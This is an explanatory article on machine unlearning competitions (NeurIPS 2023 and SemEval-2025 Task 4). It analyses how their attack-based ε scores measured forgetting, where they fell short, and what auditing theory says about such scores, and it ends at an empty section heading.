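# Machine unlearning competitions and how well their scores measured forgetting

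## What unlearning contests set out to measure

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy law. Since 2018, Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given individuals the right, with exceptions, to demand that companies delete their personal data. Many machine-learning researchers read the article as covering models trained on the data as well as the data itself. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) cautions that this reading is open to debate.

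Privacy is one of several reasons to remove data from a trained model. Rights holders object to the use of copyrighted works, and language models sometimes reproduce private details from their training text. Developers also discover after training that some examples were mislabelled, outdated or deliberately manipulated. In 2023 and 2025, researchers organised public contests in which teams competed to remove such data from a model, and ranked the teams by a numerical score.

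### Why deleting the record is not enough

Suppose a company has trained a classifier to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces, and a woman whose photographs it used asks for their removal. The company can delete the image files at once, but this doesn't change the classifier. Training on her photographs slightly shifted a very large number of parameters, and no single parameter holds her picture. Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can find and erase a training example inside a model the way a database administrator can find and erase a row.

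The surest way to remove the influence of her photographs is to discard the classifier and train a new one on all the other data. Researchers often call retraining the "gold standard" because data left out of a training run cannot affect its result. But thousands of people may make the same request, and even if a company processes requests in batches, it will have to retrain repeatedly. For the largest models, even one additional run is often too expensive.

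A company can retrain less by dividing its training data among several smaller models, combining their predictions, and retraining only the models that used the woman's photographs. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that this saves nothing if the data to be removed are scattered across all the smaller models, and that the combined system may be less accurate than a single network.

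### The standard of comparison

The woman's photographs form the *forget set*, the training examples whose influence the company must remove. All other training photographs form the *retain set*. The *retrained reference* is the classifier the company would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the classifier it produces resembles this reference.

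Training involves chance, in the initial parameter values and in the order of the images, so two runs on the same data give slightly different classifiers. The comparison is therefore between two distributions of models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the use of the term "unlearning", write D for the training data and F for the forget set. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow the same distribution as models trained on D without F. It is approximate if

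Dist(Unlearn(Train(D), F), Train(D without F)) ≤ τ,

where Dist is some chosen measure of the distance between the two distributions and τ is a tolerance. The definition leaves the choice of distance open: one may compare the models' parameters or only their behaviour. In practice, *approximate unlearning* usually means a cheap change to the trained model that aims at the reference, without a proof that it gets there.

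A classifier trained on thousands of other faces will often estimate the woman's age correctly without ever having had her picture, so under this standard the company is not trying to make its classifier fail on her photographs. On the face data that Triantafillou and colleagues used, models retrained without the forget set still classified 85.6% of it correctly. A classifier that got all of those photographs wrong would be further from the reference, and its odd behaviour might reveal that somebody had asked for a deletion.

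The company also has to preserve *utility*, which is how well the classifier still does its ordinary task on the retain set and on new faces.

Testers check for remaining influence with a *membership inference attack*, a tool from privacy research. An attacker who has one of the woman's photographs tries to guess from the classifier's behaviour whether the company trained on it. The simplest version computes a score, such as the classifier's confidence in the correct age group, and guesses "yes" if the score is above a threshold. A stronger version is the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). The attacker trains many classifiers, called *shadow models*, some with the photograph and some without it. He fits a bell curve to each group's scores and checks under which curve the real classifier's score is more likely. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and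 Tramèr, 2024) describes LiRA in detail.

An *adaptive attacker* also knows how the company tried to protect the woman and designs the attack against that method. He might run the same unlearning procedure on his own shadow models to learn what traces it leaves.

### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues separate two goals that are both often called unlearning: *removal*, which targets what the training data left in the model's parameters, and *suppression*, which targets the model's outputs. For example, the company could put a filter in front of the classifier that returns "age unknown" whenever somebody submits one of the woman's photographs. This would leave the parameters as they were before her request.

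A visitor who can only submit photographs and read the answers cannot directly tell whether the system lacks the information or suppresses it in its output. Removing training data also does not guarantee that the system will stop producing related output. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image generator retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman, which might still produce something that resembles him because generative models combine what they have learned from other material. Yoon and colleagues add a simpler case, in which the same fact may appear elsewhere in the retain set, so that even the retrained reference model answers the question.

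One way to investigate whether a model has forgotten something is to examine its internal features. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) took an image network pretrained on a large general collection, trained it further to sort pictures into ten classes, and applied twelve procedures meant to remove one whole class, in one case birds. Most of the procedures brought accuracy on birds to zero or close to it. The researchers then identified internal features specific to birds, pushed those features in a middle layer towards their values in the original network, and ran the remaining layers. Accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 100% after a procedure based on random labels, but stayed at 0% after one that reset whole layers.

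Because the restored values came from the original network, the experiment is more direct evidence that the later layers could still use information about birds than that the altered network still produced it. The twelve procedures also included retraining the pretrained network on the retain set, and accuracy on birds returned there too, to between 95.7% and 99.6% depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues attribute this to general visual features remaining from pretraining. Recoverability alone is therefore weak evidence that an unlearning method failed, and it needs to be compared with a reference.

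Work on language models suggests the same. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to derive two bounds, one on the information about a sensitive fact that is visible in the output and one on the information in the internal states. The visible information depends on the decoder, which turns internal states into words, and can be very small. The internal information depends on the rest of the network and, under the paper's assumptions, stays above zero whatever happens to the decoder. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of a small model that compresses and reconstructs features, finds that even this two-way division is too coarse, because a feature may have a small output, remain recoverable, or contribute less internally, and these outcomes need not occur together.

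Suppression can still be useful. If the danger is that users will extract a telephone number, Yoon and colleagues accept that reliably withholding it is often enough. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, presents suppression as the more pragmatic option because irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. The problem arises when a developer promises removal but presents evidence of suppression.

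### Two contests

By 2023 researchers had proposed many unlearning methods without agreeing on how to test them. Pedregosa and Triantafillou (2023) complained in *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* that some papers reported accuracy on the forget set, others the distance to a fully retrained model, and others the error rate of membership inference attacks, so their results could not be compared. The measures can also disagree. Triantafillou and colleagues later found that methods whose forget-set accuracy was similarly close to the retrained model's could differ greatly on the contest's own measure of forgetting. The organisers wanted a common protocol for comparing methods directly, and they hoped that an open contest would bring in new ones. In *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023) they described designing a metric as a research project in its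 own right and did not claim that theirs was perfect.

The first contest was part of the 2023 programme of NeurIPS, a major annual machine learning conference. Its organisers came from Google DeepMind, Google Research, the University of Warwick, the challenge organisation ChaLearn and several other institutions. They had planned to start in mid-July, but legal issues delayed them, as they explained in *An update on the start date of the competition* (2023). The contest ran from 11 September to 30 November on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The task closely resembled the woman's case. The organisers had trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, to sort faces into ten age groups. Entrants had to write code that would remove the influence of a group of people from the network. This group made up about 2% of the training images. The contest's system ran the submitted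 code, and entrants never had access to the trained network or the real faces. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, 1,338 people in 1,121 teams took part.

The second was Task 4 of SemEval-2025, part of a long-running series of shared tasks on language analysis. Researchers from Amazon, the University of California, Los Angeles, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, EPFL in Switzerland and the University of Minnesota announced it in July 2024, released the data in September and evaluated the entries in January 2025. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers further trained two versions of the open language model OLMo, with one billion and seven billion parameters, until the models had memorised a set of documents. These were invented short stories, invented biographies containing details such as social security numbers and home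 addresses, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Entrants had to make the models forget half of the documents and retain the rest. The paper reports 24 teams and over 100 submissions, while the SemEval task website reports 26 teams and nearly 100 submissions.

The two contests differ in whether they compared entries with retrained reference models, which affects what their scores can show. The NeurIPS organisers were able to train hundreds of these models for the comparison. Ramakrishna and colleagues considered such a comparison infeasible for language models because it would mean repeating the entire training from scratch, so they scored the models' answers without one.

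### Three questions to ask of a score

A forgetting score depends on the attack used to test the model. An attack that fails to find a person's photographs may simply be too weak. Aerni and colleagues re-examined five methods for protecting training data, none of them an unlearning method. When they adapted the attack to each method and aimed it at the most exposed examples, they measured about ten times as much leakage as standard evaluations had suggested. The NeurIPS organisers kept the details of their attacks secret during the contest so that entrants could not tailor their code to them. This was a sensible precaution, but it does not show how an entry would fare against an attacker who studied it and adapted the attack accordingly.

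A score can report the average case or the worst case, and the two can differ greatly. Aerni and colleagues show this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which reveals whether one particular person was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. The average leak shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, but the named person is still fully exposed. The NeurIPS organisers considered scoring each entry by its worst example, but decided against it because they feared that the result would be too pessimistic and that many entries might score alike. That is a fair reason when the goal is to rank algorithms, but an average is of little use to the woman who asked for her photographs to be removed.

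Yoon and colleagues argue that many tests of language models allow an entry to raise its score without removing anything, because they count a failure to give the expected answer as forgetting. ROUGE, a common measure, records how much of a reference text reappears in the model's output. A model that refuses every question about the forget set can score close to zero, even though a reference model retrained without that data might still give partly correct answers and score higher. They also describe a developer who has trained a model, without permission, on another system's worked solutions to mathematical problems. If the model afterwards declines to answer those problems, it passes a test made up of them. It may still be better at mathematics in general because of the data the developer was supposed to remove, and only giving new problems to both the model and a reference trained without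 the solutions would reveal this.

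## How the NeurIPS 2023 contest scored forgetting

To score an entry, the NeurIPS organisers compared the networks it produced with hundreds of retrained ones. For each photograph in the forget set, they measured how well an attacker could tell from a network's output whether the network had unlearned the photograph or had never been trained on it. Entries earned more points when the attacker did worse.

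### The task

The photographs came from CASIA-SURF, a collection built to test whether face recognition systems can detect fake faces. The contest's version had about 30,400 images, roughly four fifths of them for training. A forget set of about 2% of the training images therefore had a little under 500 photographs. After 30 passes over the training images, the original network classified 98.98% of them and 96.43% of the test images correctly.

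The organisers never divided one person's photographs between the forget set and the retain set. Otherwise, a network retrained on the retain set might still have learned that person's face. The forget set covered only two of the ten age groups, and nearly all of it belonged to the most common one. A high score is therefore not direct evidence that an entry could forget someone from a small age group, where the network has few similar faces to learn from.

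Each entrant's code received the trained network, the retain set and the forget set, and had to return an altered network. In *Some questions about the fairness of the competition*, an entrant posting to the contest's mailing list as 400 bug (2023) worried that some teams might work with easier networks or data. Eleni Triantafillou, one of the organisers, replied that every submission would use the same architecture and inputs. In *Training History Availability for Unlearning*, Van Waerebeke (2023) asked whether entrants would have records of the original training, such as when each forget-set image was used, or an earlier saved copy of the network. Triantafillou confirmed that entrants would have neither and acknowledged that this excluded some approaches.

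The system ran each entry 512 times, and all the runs had to finish within eight hours, an average of 56 seconds per run. The organisers had aimed for a limit of about 20% of retraining time. Finishing faster than the limit did not raise an entry's score. All 512 runs used the same forget set. Triantafillou (2023) explained to an entrant in *Competition launched!* that the purpose of the runs was to estimate the distribution of networks that one method produces.

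During the contest, entrants could see their scores on a public leaderboard. For the final ranking, the organisers used a different random seed to draw a second split into retain set and forget set with the same properties, so a method that happened to suit one particular group of people would lose that advantage. The second split did not protect against methods tuned to the scoring procedure itself, because both rankings used the same procedure.

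### What entrants knew about the attacks

The organisers relied on keeping the attacks secret to guard against that danger. In their scoring document, dated August 2023 and released at the launch in September, they withheld the function that turns a network's output into a single number and the rules the attacks use to classify that number.

The scoring method was only partly secret. Pedregosa and Triantafillou had already announced that the contest would use tools inspired by LiRA. In July, Shen (2023) pointed out in *On Evaluation Framework* that LiRA uses only the network's confidence, and asked whether the contest would also examine parameters or internal activations. The scoring document then disclosed that the attacks would use only outputs. Entrants also received a score for each submission, so they could keep whatever raised it without knowing why. Triantafillou and colleagues later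 acknowledged that teams had developed their methods by iterating on this metric. The contest's website, Machine Unlearning Competition, announced the release of the scoring code in May 2024, half a year after the last submissions.

### The definition behind the score

The organisers of the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition took their definition from differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. Write A for the training procedure, D for the training data, S for the forget set and U for the unlearning method. The retrained reference is then A(D without S), and the unlearned network is U(A(D), S, D). Both are random. The method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible networks,

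Pr[A(D without S) in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) in R] + δ

and

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without S) in R] + δ.

R might be all networks that put the woman in the correct age group with more than 90% confidence. Suppose that 20% of retrained networks do so, that δ is 0 and that ε is 0.5. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, between 12% and 33% of unlearned networks must also do so. If ε and δ are both 0, the two distributions are identical and unlearning is exact. The organisers fixed δ, which allows for rare exceptions, at one small value and compared entries by ε, where lower is better.

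This definition is weaker than the ones that inspired it, because it applies only to one fixed dataset and one fixed forget set. The earlier definitions also cover datasets and forget sets chosen by an adversary. The contest's definition is also weaker than differential privacy for groups. If the original training satisfied that condition for groups as large as the forget set, a company could meet the definition without changing the network. The organisers thought that such a guarantee might reduce accuracy more than unlearning requires.

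Nobody can check every set R, but each attack checks two of them. An attacker receives a network and must call it "unlearned" or "retrained". Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of retrained networks that he calls unlearned, and FNR, the false negative rate, the share of unlearned networks that he calls retrained. The networks that he calls unlearned form one possible R. Unlearned networks fall into it with probability 1 − FNR and retrained networks with probability FPR, so the second inequality becomes

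1 − FNR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

The networks that he calls retrained form another R, and the first inequality becomes

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × FNR + δ.

Solving both for ε and taking the larger result gives the formula that the contest used, with natural logarithms:

ε = max{ log[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], log[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR] }.

If an attacker only guesses, the two error rates add up to 1, and the formula gives 0 when δ = 0. A successful attack is evidence that ε is at least a certain size, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

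### From 1,024 networks to one number

In principle, the attacker could inspect all of a network's parameters, but the organisers judged this impractical because there are so many. Triantafillou and colleagues add that access to the parameters had not always improved attacks in earlier research. The organisers therefore summarised each network's response to a photograph as a single number.

The organisers showed one photograph of the woman to 512 networks they had trained without the forget set, each with a different random seed, and to the 512 networks that an entry had produced. They recorded the probability p that each network assigned to her correct age group. They then applied logit scaling, which replaces p with log(p / (1 − p)), turning 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into about 2.2 and 0.99 into about 4.6. The scaling spreads out values that would otherwise crowd together just below 1 and brings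 their distribution closer to a bell curve. Because it preserves the order of the values, it does not change how well a threshold can separate the two sets of values.

The attacker now has two lists of 512 numbers. A *single-threshold attack* uses one cutoff and assigns every value above it to the list with the higher median. A *double-threshold attack* uses two cutoffs and assigns every value between them to the list whose values are less spread out. The organisers tried many cutoffs.

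Both kinds of attack were needed. The best possible test compares how likely a value is under each of the two distributions. For two bell curves of equal width, a single threshold is enough to do this. If both curves have the same centre but one is narrower, a single threshold works poorly, because values near the centre are more likely to come from the narrow curve and values far from it on either side are more likely to come from the wide one. Triantafillou and colleagues report that unlearning methods produced distributions of many shapes and that one threshold could not separate all of them well from those of retrained networks.

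These attacks also detect *over-unlearning*, which here means that a network behaves more abnormally on the forget set than one that never saw it. If an entry makes the network fail on the woman's photograph, the unlearned networks will have unusually low confidence in her correct age group. A cut can separate them from the retrained networks just as it could if their confidence were unusually high. An entry therefore could not earn points simply by making the network wrong about everyone in the forget set.

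The day after the launch, Tang (2023) asked in *Expressivity of decision rules for FPR/FNR estimation* whether the organisers had kept the rules simple to avoid overfitting. Triantafillou and colleagues later gave this as their reason for stopping at two thresholds. With more thresholds, an attack might fit chance patterns in these 1,024 values instead of a real difference between the distributions. Some overfitting was still possible because the organisers chose the best thresholds and measured their error rates on the same values. Overfitting makes the attacks look somewhat stronger than they would be on fresh networks, which lowers the entries' scores.

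Reducing the output to one number also discards how the network divides its remaining confidence among the other nine age groups. *Unlearning Comparator* (2025), a visual tool for comparing unlearning methods, borrows the contest's idea of a strong attacker but lets the attacker use a second number, the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the network spreads its confidence. Because the contest's attacks examined only confidence on the forget-set photographs, a network that merely produced the right confidence on them would have earned as many points as one that had forgotten the data.

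For each photograph, the organisers computed ε for every attack and kept the largest value. If the strongest attack on the woman's photograph mislabels 10% of the retrained networks as unlearned and 20% of the unlearned networks as retrained, and δ is 0, the first term of the formula is log(0.90 / 0.20) = log 4.5, or about 1.50. The second is log(0.80 / 0.10) = log 8, or about 2.08. The estimate is the larger of the two, 2.08.

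Shen had also asked whether the contest would judge attacks by their average accuracy or by what they achieve with few false alarms. The formula takes account of both, and false alarms can matter greatly. An attack might recognise only 10% of the unlearned networks but mistake only 1% of the retrained ones for unlearned ones. It would be right in 54.5% of cases, hardly better than a coin toss and well below the 85% for the attack in the previous paragraph. Yet its ε would be higher, at log(0.10 / 0.01) = log 10, or about 2.30. This is reasonable for privacy, because identifications that are nearly always correct harm the people they concern, even if the attacker can seldom make them.

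It also makes the estimate sensitive to chance. One per cent of 512 is about five networks. If ten retrained networks had fallen on the wrong side of the cut, ε would have been about 1.6. The organisers' August document sets out a more cautious version of the formula, which replaces the two error rates with statistical confidence limits. The organisers used the plain estimates to save computation and said only that they might apply the limits to the top submissions.

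### From ε to a final score

The organisers sorted the values of ε into bins 0.5 wide, numbered from 1. A photograph in bin n earns 2 / 2^n points, half as many as one in the bin before. The woman's photograph, with an ε of 2.08, falls into the fifth bin and earns 2 / 32 = 0.0625 points.

The last column below gives the share of networks that an attacker would classify correctly at the upper end of each bin, assuming that δ = 0 and that the attacker makes both kinds of error equally often.

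| Bin | ε | Points | Attacker's accuracy at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.25 | 82% |
| 4 | 1.5 to 2.0 | 0.125 | 88% |
| 5 | 2.0 to 2.5 | 0.0625 | 92% |
| 13 | 6.0 to 6.5 | 0.0002 | over 99% |

A photograph can thus earn the full point even if such an attacker is right about three times in five. The bins stop at 6.5 because of the sample size. With 512 networks of each kind, the smallest nonzero error rate is 1/512, and if both rates equal that, ε is log 511, or about 6.24.

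Anyone recomputing these scores should number the bins as the August 2023 document does. Triantafillou and colleagues define the bin number as ε / 0.5 rounded down, which is 0 for the best bin and would give it 2 points. But they also write that the numbering starts at 1, so the formula evidently lacks a "+ 1".

The forgetting score F is the average number of points over all photographs in the forget set. It can reach 1 at most. The organisers then adjusted it for utility:

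final score = F × (retain accuracy, unlearned / retrained) × (test accuracy, unlearned / retrained).

Each accuracy is an average over the 512 networks. Suppose an entry has an F of 0.50, its networks reach 98% on the retain set and 93% on the test set, and the retrained networks reach 99% and 96%. The final score is 0.50 × 0.990 × 0.969, or about 0.48. The three-point gap in test accuracy lowers the score by about 3%, whereas moving every photograph from the second bin to the first would double it. An entrant with limited time therefore had more to gain from improving F, as long as accuracy fell only moderately.

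The adjustment formula has no upper limit on the accuracy ratios, so an entry would gain if its networks were more accurate than the retrained ones, although the stated goal was to come close to them. Accuracy was also measured as the share of all images classified correctly, and one age group was far more common than the others. An entry could therefore become much worse at recognising a rare age group while losing little of its score. The organisers conceded that no single number could preserve all the information about forgetting, utility and speed, and they considered reporting the parts separately after the contest.

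### What the average conceals

Suppose one entry puts 90% of the photographs into the best bin but leaves the other 10% fully exposed, so that an attack on those separates the two kinds of network without error. Its F is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0, or about 0.90. It easily beats a second entry that puts every photograph into the second bin and has an F of 0.50. But in a forget set of 500 photographs, the first entry leaves 50 fully exposed, while the second leaves none with an ε of 1 or more. If the woman's picture is among those 50, the losing entry would have protected her far better.

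Halving the points from each bin to the next adds to this effect. An entry gains half a point by moving a photograph from the second bin to the first, but less than 0.008 points by moving one from the eighth to the seventh, although ε falls by the same amount. Teams trying to climb the leaderboard therefore had good reason to perfect their scores on photographs that were already easy to forget and little reason to work on the most exposed ones.

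Some photographs in the forget set may need hardly any unlearning. *When unlearning is free* (2025) applied the contest's measure to methods that skipped the forget-set examples that had little influence on the model. It found no discernible difference in forgetting quality between these methods and those that used the full forget set.

The organisers computed ε separately for each photograph because some examples are much harder to forget than others, and because outputs for different photographs fall into different ranges, so pooling them is unreliable. They then averaged over these differences. They had rejected using the largest ε in the forget set because it was too pessimistic and too likely to produce ties. They also considered quantiles, such as the value of ε that 90% of photographs stay below, but preferred bins because they allow a finer-grained comparison. Bins are also less sensitive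 to noise than the raw values of ε.

Later evidence supports their fear of ties. Triantafillou and colleagues added up each photograph's ε over twelve unlearning methods, for a maximum possible total of about 72. Some photographs came close to that total, so every method must have left them badly exposed. Scoring each method by its highest ε would therefore have given all twelve nearly the same poor result.

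Such a tie would have been of little use for awarding prizes, but the woman would have learned from it that none of the methods protected everybody, which the average does not show. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2024) argues that people without a strict guarantee care mainly about the worst outcome for themselves, so a test of unlearning should measure the worst case. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that tests on randomly chosen examples tend to underestimate leakage, because models memorise some examples more than others, and it recommends judging privacy example by example. The contest's procedure produces the numbers needed for this, so the organisers could have kept F for the ranking and also published the share of photographs with an ε above some fixed value.

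### Attacks with a zero error rate

If an attack made no errors of either kind, the organisers set ε to infinity, since the two lists were perfectly separate. If exactly one of the error rates was zero, they discarded the attack.

This second rule discards results that look like strong evidence, because they can arise by chance even when unlearning is perfect. In that case, both lists come from the same distribution. If the highest of the 1,024 values belongs to an unlearned network, the attacker can place the cut just below it and call only that network unlearned. There are then no false positives, so the formula divides by zero and ε appears infinite. The organisers believed that a single zero was usually an accident of this kind, caused by having only 512 values on each side.

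The rule can also discard a cut that reveals a real difference, though a neighbouring cut usually preserves the finding. Suppose 40% of the unlearned networks give a value above 3 and none of the retrained networks do. A cut at 3 has no false positives, so the organisers ignore it. If the attacker lowers the cut until exactly one retrained network lies above it, the false positive rate is 1/512 and the attack still recognises at least 40% of the unlearned networks. The estimate is then at least log(0.40 × 512), or about 5.3, and the photograph scores less than 0.001 points.

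This safeguard depends on how finely the organisers spaced the cuts. If the two lists barely overlap, one cut may have no false positives and the next no false negatives. The organisers would discard both, and the photograph's score could be too good as a result.

### One starting network

The definition treats the original network as random too, because a different random seed in the first training run would have produced a different one. To follow the definition closely, the organisers would have had to train many original networks, apply each entry to all of them, and compare the results with the retrained networks. Instead, they started all 512 runs of every entry from the same original network. Triantafillou and colleagues give efficiency and practicality as the reasons.

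All variation among the unlearned networks therefore had to come from the unlearning method. A method with no random step produces the same network in all 512 runs, and so the same value for the woman's photograph. The retrained networks differ, so their values are spread out. An attacker can separate the two lists almost perfectly by placing one cut just below the repeated value and another just above it, even if that value lies in the middle of the spread. If the same method had started from 512 different original networks, its values might have been spread much like those of the retrained networks, and it might have earned a good score.

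The contest thus tested whether a method generated enough randomness of its own, which the definition does not require. Further training on the retain set adds some randomness because the images arrive in random order. An entrant could add more by adding noise to the parameters or resetting some of them to random values. After the contest, the organisers re-ran the leading entries and measured how much the single starting network had affected them.

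Each entry also received only one estimate of F on each split. Estimating a margin of error would have required repeating the whole procedure, so the leaderboard did not show whether a small gap between two entries was due to chance.

### Measures that the organisers did not score

Pedregosa and Triantafillou had announced statistical tests of forgetting alongside the attacks, and Tang suggested a well-known one, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It measures the largest difference between the cumulative shares of two samples. For a single cut, the difference equals 1 − FPR − FNR. This would be 0.70 for the attack with error rates of 10% and 20%, and 0.09 for the one that recognises 10% of the unlearned networks with 1% false alarms. The test would therefore rank these attacks in the opposite order from ε and give little weight to attacks that recognise few networks but rarely raise false alarms.

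Other researchers had compared parameters directly, for example by measuring the distance between the parameters of the unlearned network and those of a retrained one. Triantafillou and colleagues object that this distance is hard to interpret. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and even changing the order of the training images leads to different parameters. Comparing distributions of parameters instead accounts for the randomness in training but takes more computation.

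Another test measures *relearning time*, the number of training passes the unlearned network needs to learn the forget set again. If it needs far fewer than a network that never saw those photographs, some of their influence probably remained. This test could have exposed an entry that changed the network's confidence on the woman's photographs but left most of what it had learned from them in place.

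## What theory says a score built from attacks can show

The contest's formula for ε rests on two inequalities that limit the error rates of every attacker. One of them can be written as

FPR + e^ε × FNR ≥ 1 − δ,

and the other is the same with FPR and FNR exchanged. More computing power doesn't help the attacker to escape these limits.

### What a successful attack proves

Suppose a company claims that its method achieves an ε of 1 with δ = 0, and an attacker makes each kind of error 10% of the time. The left side is then 0.10 + 2.72 × 0.10, or about 0.37. This is less than 1, so the claim is false. The inequality holds only if e^ε is at least 9, which means ε is at least log 9, or about 2.20. A better attacker could raise this minimum, but the results of weaker attackers don't lower it.

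If the attacker just tosses a coin, both error rates are 0.5 and the inequality holds for every ε from 0 upwards. This is true whether the method is perfect or returns the original network unchanged, so the failed attack does not rule out any value of ε. To prove a maximum for ε, the company would need a mathematical argument about the method showing that every possible attacker fails. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that the failure of a poor attacker "does not say much". The strongest attack in the contest was the strongest only among those with one or two thresholds.

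*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) shows how hard a failed attack can be to interpret. The researchers built an auditor that calculates a minimum for ε with 95% confidence, and applied it to methods with and without mathematical guarantees. One method with a guarantee, model clipping, keeps the parameters within a fixed range and adds random noise to them. The researchers loosened its guarantee until the maximum for ε was 100,000, which is practically no guarantee, yet the auditor's minimum stayed near 0. Either the method unlearns far better than its guarantee requires, or the auditor is too weak to detect what remains. The gap was much smaller on simpler problems that are easier to analyse, where a guaranteed maximum of 10 went with a measured minimum of about 2.5.

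A method without a guarantee gave equally ambiguous results. It raises the network's error on the forget set for a few passes and then trains on the retain set. The auditor proved that its ε was at least 79.5 on a model trained on small images, but only that it was at least 0.17 on one trained on Shakespeare's plays. The method may have worked on the plays, or the auditor may have failed to detect remaining traces of the forget set.

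### How many networks a proof needs

The inequalities apply to true error rates, but the organisers could only count errors among 512 networks of each kind. This limited their finite estimates of ε to log 511, or about 6.24. With N networks of each kind, the limit is log(N − 1), so measuring an ε of 10 would take about 22,000 of each.

When an attack made no errors, the contest assigned it an infinite ε, which is stronger than the evidence supports. If an attack makes no errors on 512 networks of each kind, both true error rates could still be about 0.7%. Even if the attacker had fixed the cut in advance, he could conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is at least about 4.9. This hardly affected the ranking, since a photograph with an ε of 4.9 earns only about 0.002 points, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to quote ε as a measured property of a method.

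Sarmasarkar and colleagues found the same limit. With only ten runs, their simplest auditor could not prove an ε above 0, even if it made no mistakes. With 200,000 test points, it could prove an ε of at most about 10.2 for a mechanism whose guarantee allowed an ε of 800.

Their main auditor gets around the ceiling by making many guesses in each run. It trains a network on the retain set and a random half of 4,500 candidate examples, then applies the unlearning method to that half. For each of 3,000 candidates, it guesses whether the resulting network had unlearned the example or never seen it. If ε is small, getting far more than half of these guesses right is so improbable that ten runs are enough to prove a very large minimum for ε. For a method that only continued training on the retain set, the minimum was 81.5. These values describe the forget set as a whole, so they are not comparable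 with the contest's ε for single photographs.

### From millions of parameters to one number

The definition of unlearning covers every set of networks, but the contest's attacks use only a network's confidence on one photograph. Relying on this value alone can hide a difference between unlearned and retrained networks, but cannot create one.

To see why, let g(θ) be the confidence that a network with parameters θ assigns to the woman's correct age group. An attacker picks a range B of confidence values and checks whether g(θ) falls inside it. The networks for which it does form a set, R = {θ : g(θ) in B}. If the definition's two inequalities hold for all sets of networks with some ε, they hold for every such R, and therefore for all ranges of confidence with the same ε. The true ε for the output can thus be smaller than the true ε for the parameters but never larger, which is an example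 of the data-processing inequality from information theory. An estimate from 512 values can still exceed the true figure by chance.

Scoring each photograph separately can also miss what an attacker learns by combining them. Suppose an attacker who looks at a single photograph can tell unlearned from retrained networks 55% of the time, with both kinds of error equally common. The ε for that photograph is log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20, and it earns the full point. If this is true of all 500 photographs in the forget set, F is 1. But if the attacker made a guess from each of the 500 photographs and went with the majority, he would be right about 99% of the time, provided the guesses were independent. In a real network the guesses would be partly correlated and he would gain less, but the contest's score would be the same.

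### A filter that would pass

An unlearning method could exploit this loss of information. For example, it could leave every parameter of the original network unchanged and add a filter that lists the forget-set photographs. For a photograph on the list, the filter would return a confidence drawn at random from the values that retrained networks give for it. All other photographs would go to the original network.

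For each photograph in the forget set, the outputs now follow the same distribution as those of retrained networks. Thresholds can separate the two only by chance, so the filter would get the same F as retraining from scratch. Accuracy on the retain set and the test set would not change. But the network would still contain everything it learned from the woman's photographs, and a slightly cropped copy might get past the filter. If the filter counts as part of the network, its true ε is infinite, because every unlearned network contains the list and no retrained network does.

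This filter would have been hard to enter in the contest, because entries had to return a network of the original architecture and entrants had no retrained networks from which to copy the right confidences. Those obstacles came from the rules, and the scoring formula itself would not have penalised the filter. A less obvious version would be to train the network further, without a separate filter, until its confidence on the forget set looks right.

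### How far the attacks adapted to each entry

The contest's evaluator did some of what an adaptive attacker does. It ran each submitted method itself and chose the thresholds that worked best against that method on each photograph. An attack with one threshold for all methods and photographs would have been much weaker.

Before the first entry arrived, the organisers had fixed the forget sets, which number the attacks used, and the rule that attacks could see only outputs, so the evaluator could not respond to what an entry's code did. By contrast, an attacker who read the filter's code would submit a cropped photograph, or another picture of the same woman, and compare the answers.

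### Secret tests and published tests

The filter shows why the organisers kept their attacks secret. With prizes at stake, some teams that knew the attacks would probably have worked on the one number the evaluator used, and the ranking would then have rewarded knowledge of the test. Secrecy does little harm to a team whose method really removes the data.

In security engineering, however, a defence is supposed to hold even if the attacker knows exactly how it works, because such knowledge tends to get out. Sarmasarkar and colleagues follow this principle by assuming an attacker who knows the training algorithm, the unlearning algorithm, the network's initial parameters and the order of the training data, and lacks only the random noise the algorithms add. The guarantees of the two certified methods they test on neural networks still hold under these conditions, though one holds only when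 training uses all the data at every step.

A defender with a valid guarantee also gains nothing from knowing the test, since the inequality limits every attack, whether or not it was published beforehand. Without a guarantee, knowing the test matters. A high score under a secret test may mean the method removed the data, or only that its author did not know what to imitate.

Keeping the test secret was the better choice for ranking the 2023 entries. The contest was about approximate methods, which generally have no known ε, and a published test of a single output would have been easy to exploit. But secrecy adds little to what a high score proves about forgetting, because future attackers can use other tests. The organisers could have described the permitted attacks in advance and kept only the random choices secret, as they did with the second forget set. This would have worked only with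 a much wider range of attacks, including some that read parameters or submit altered photographs.

### Whether parameters can show unlearning at all

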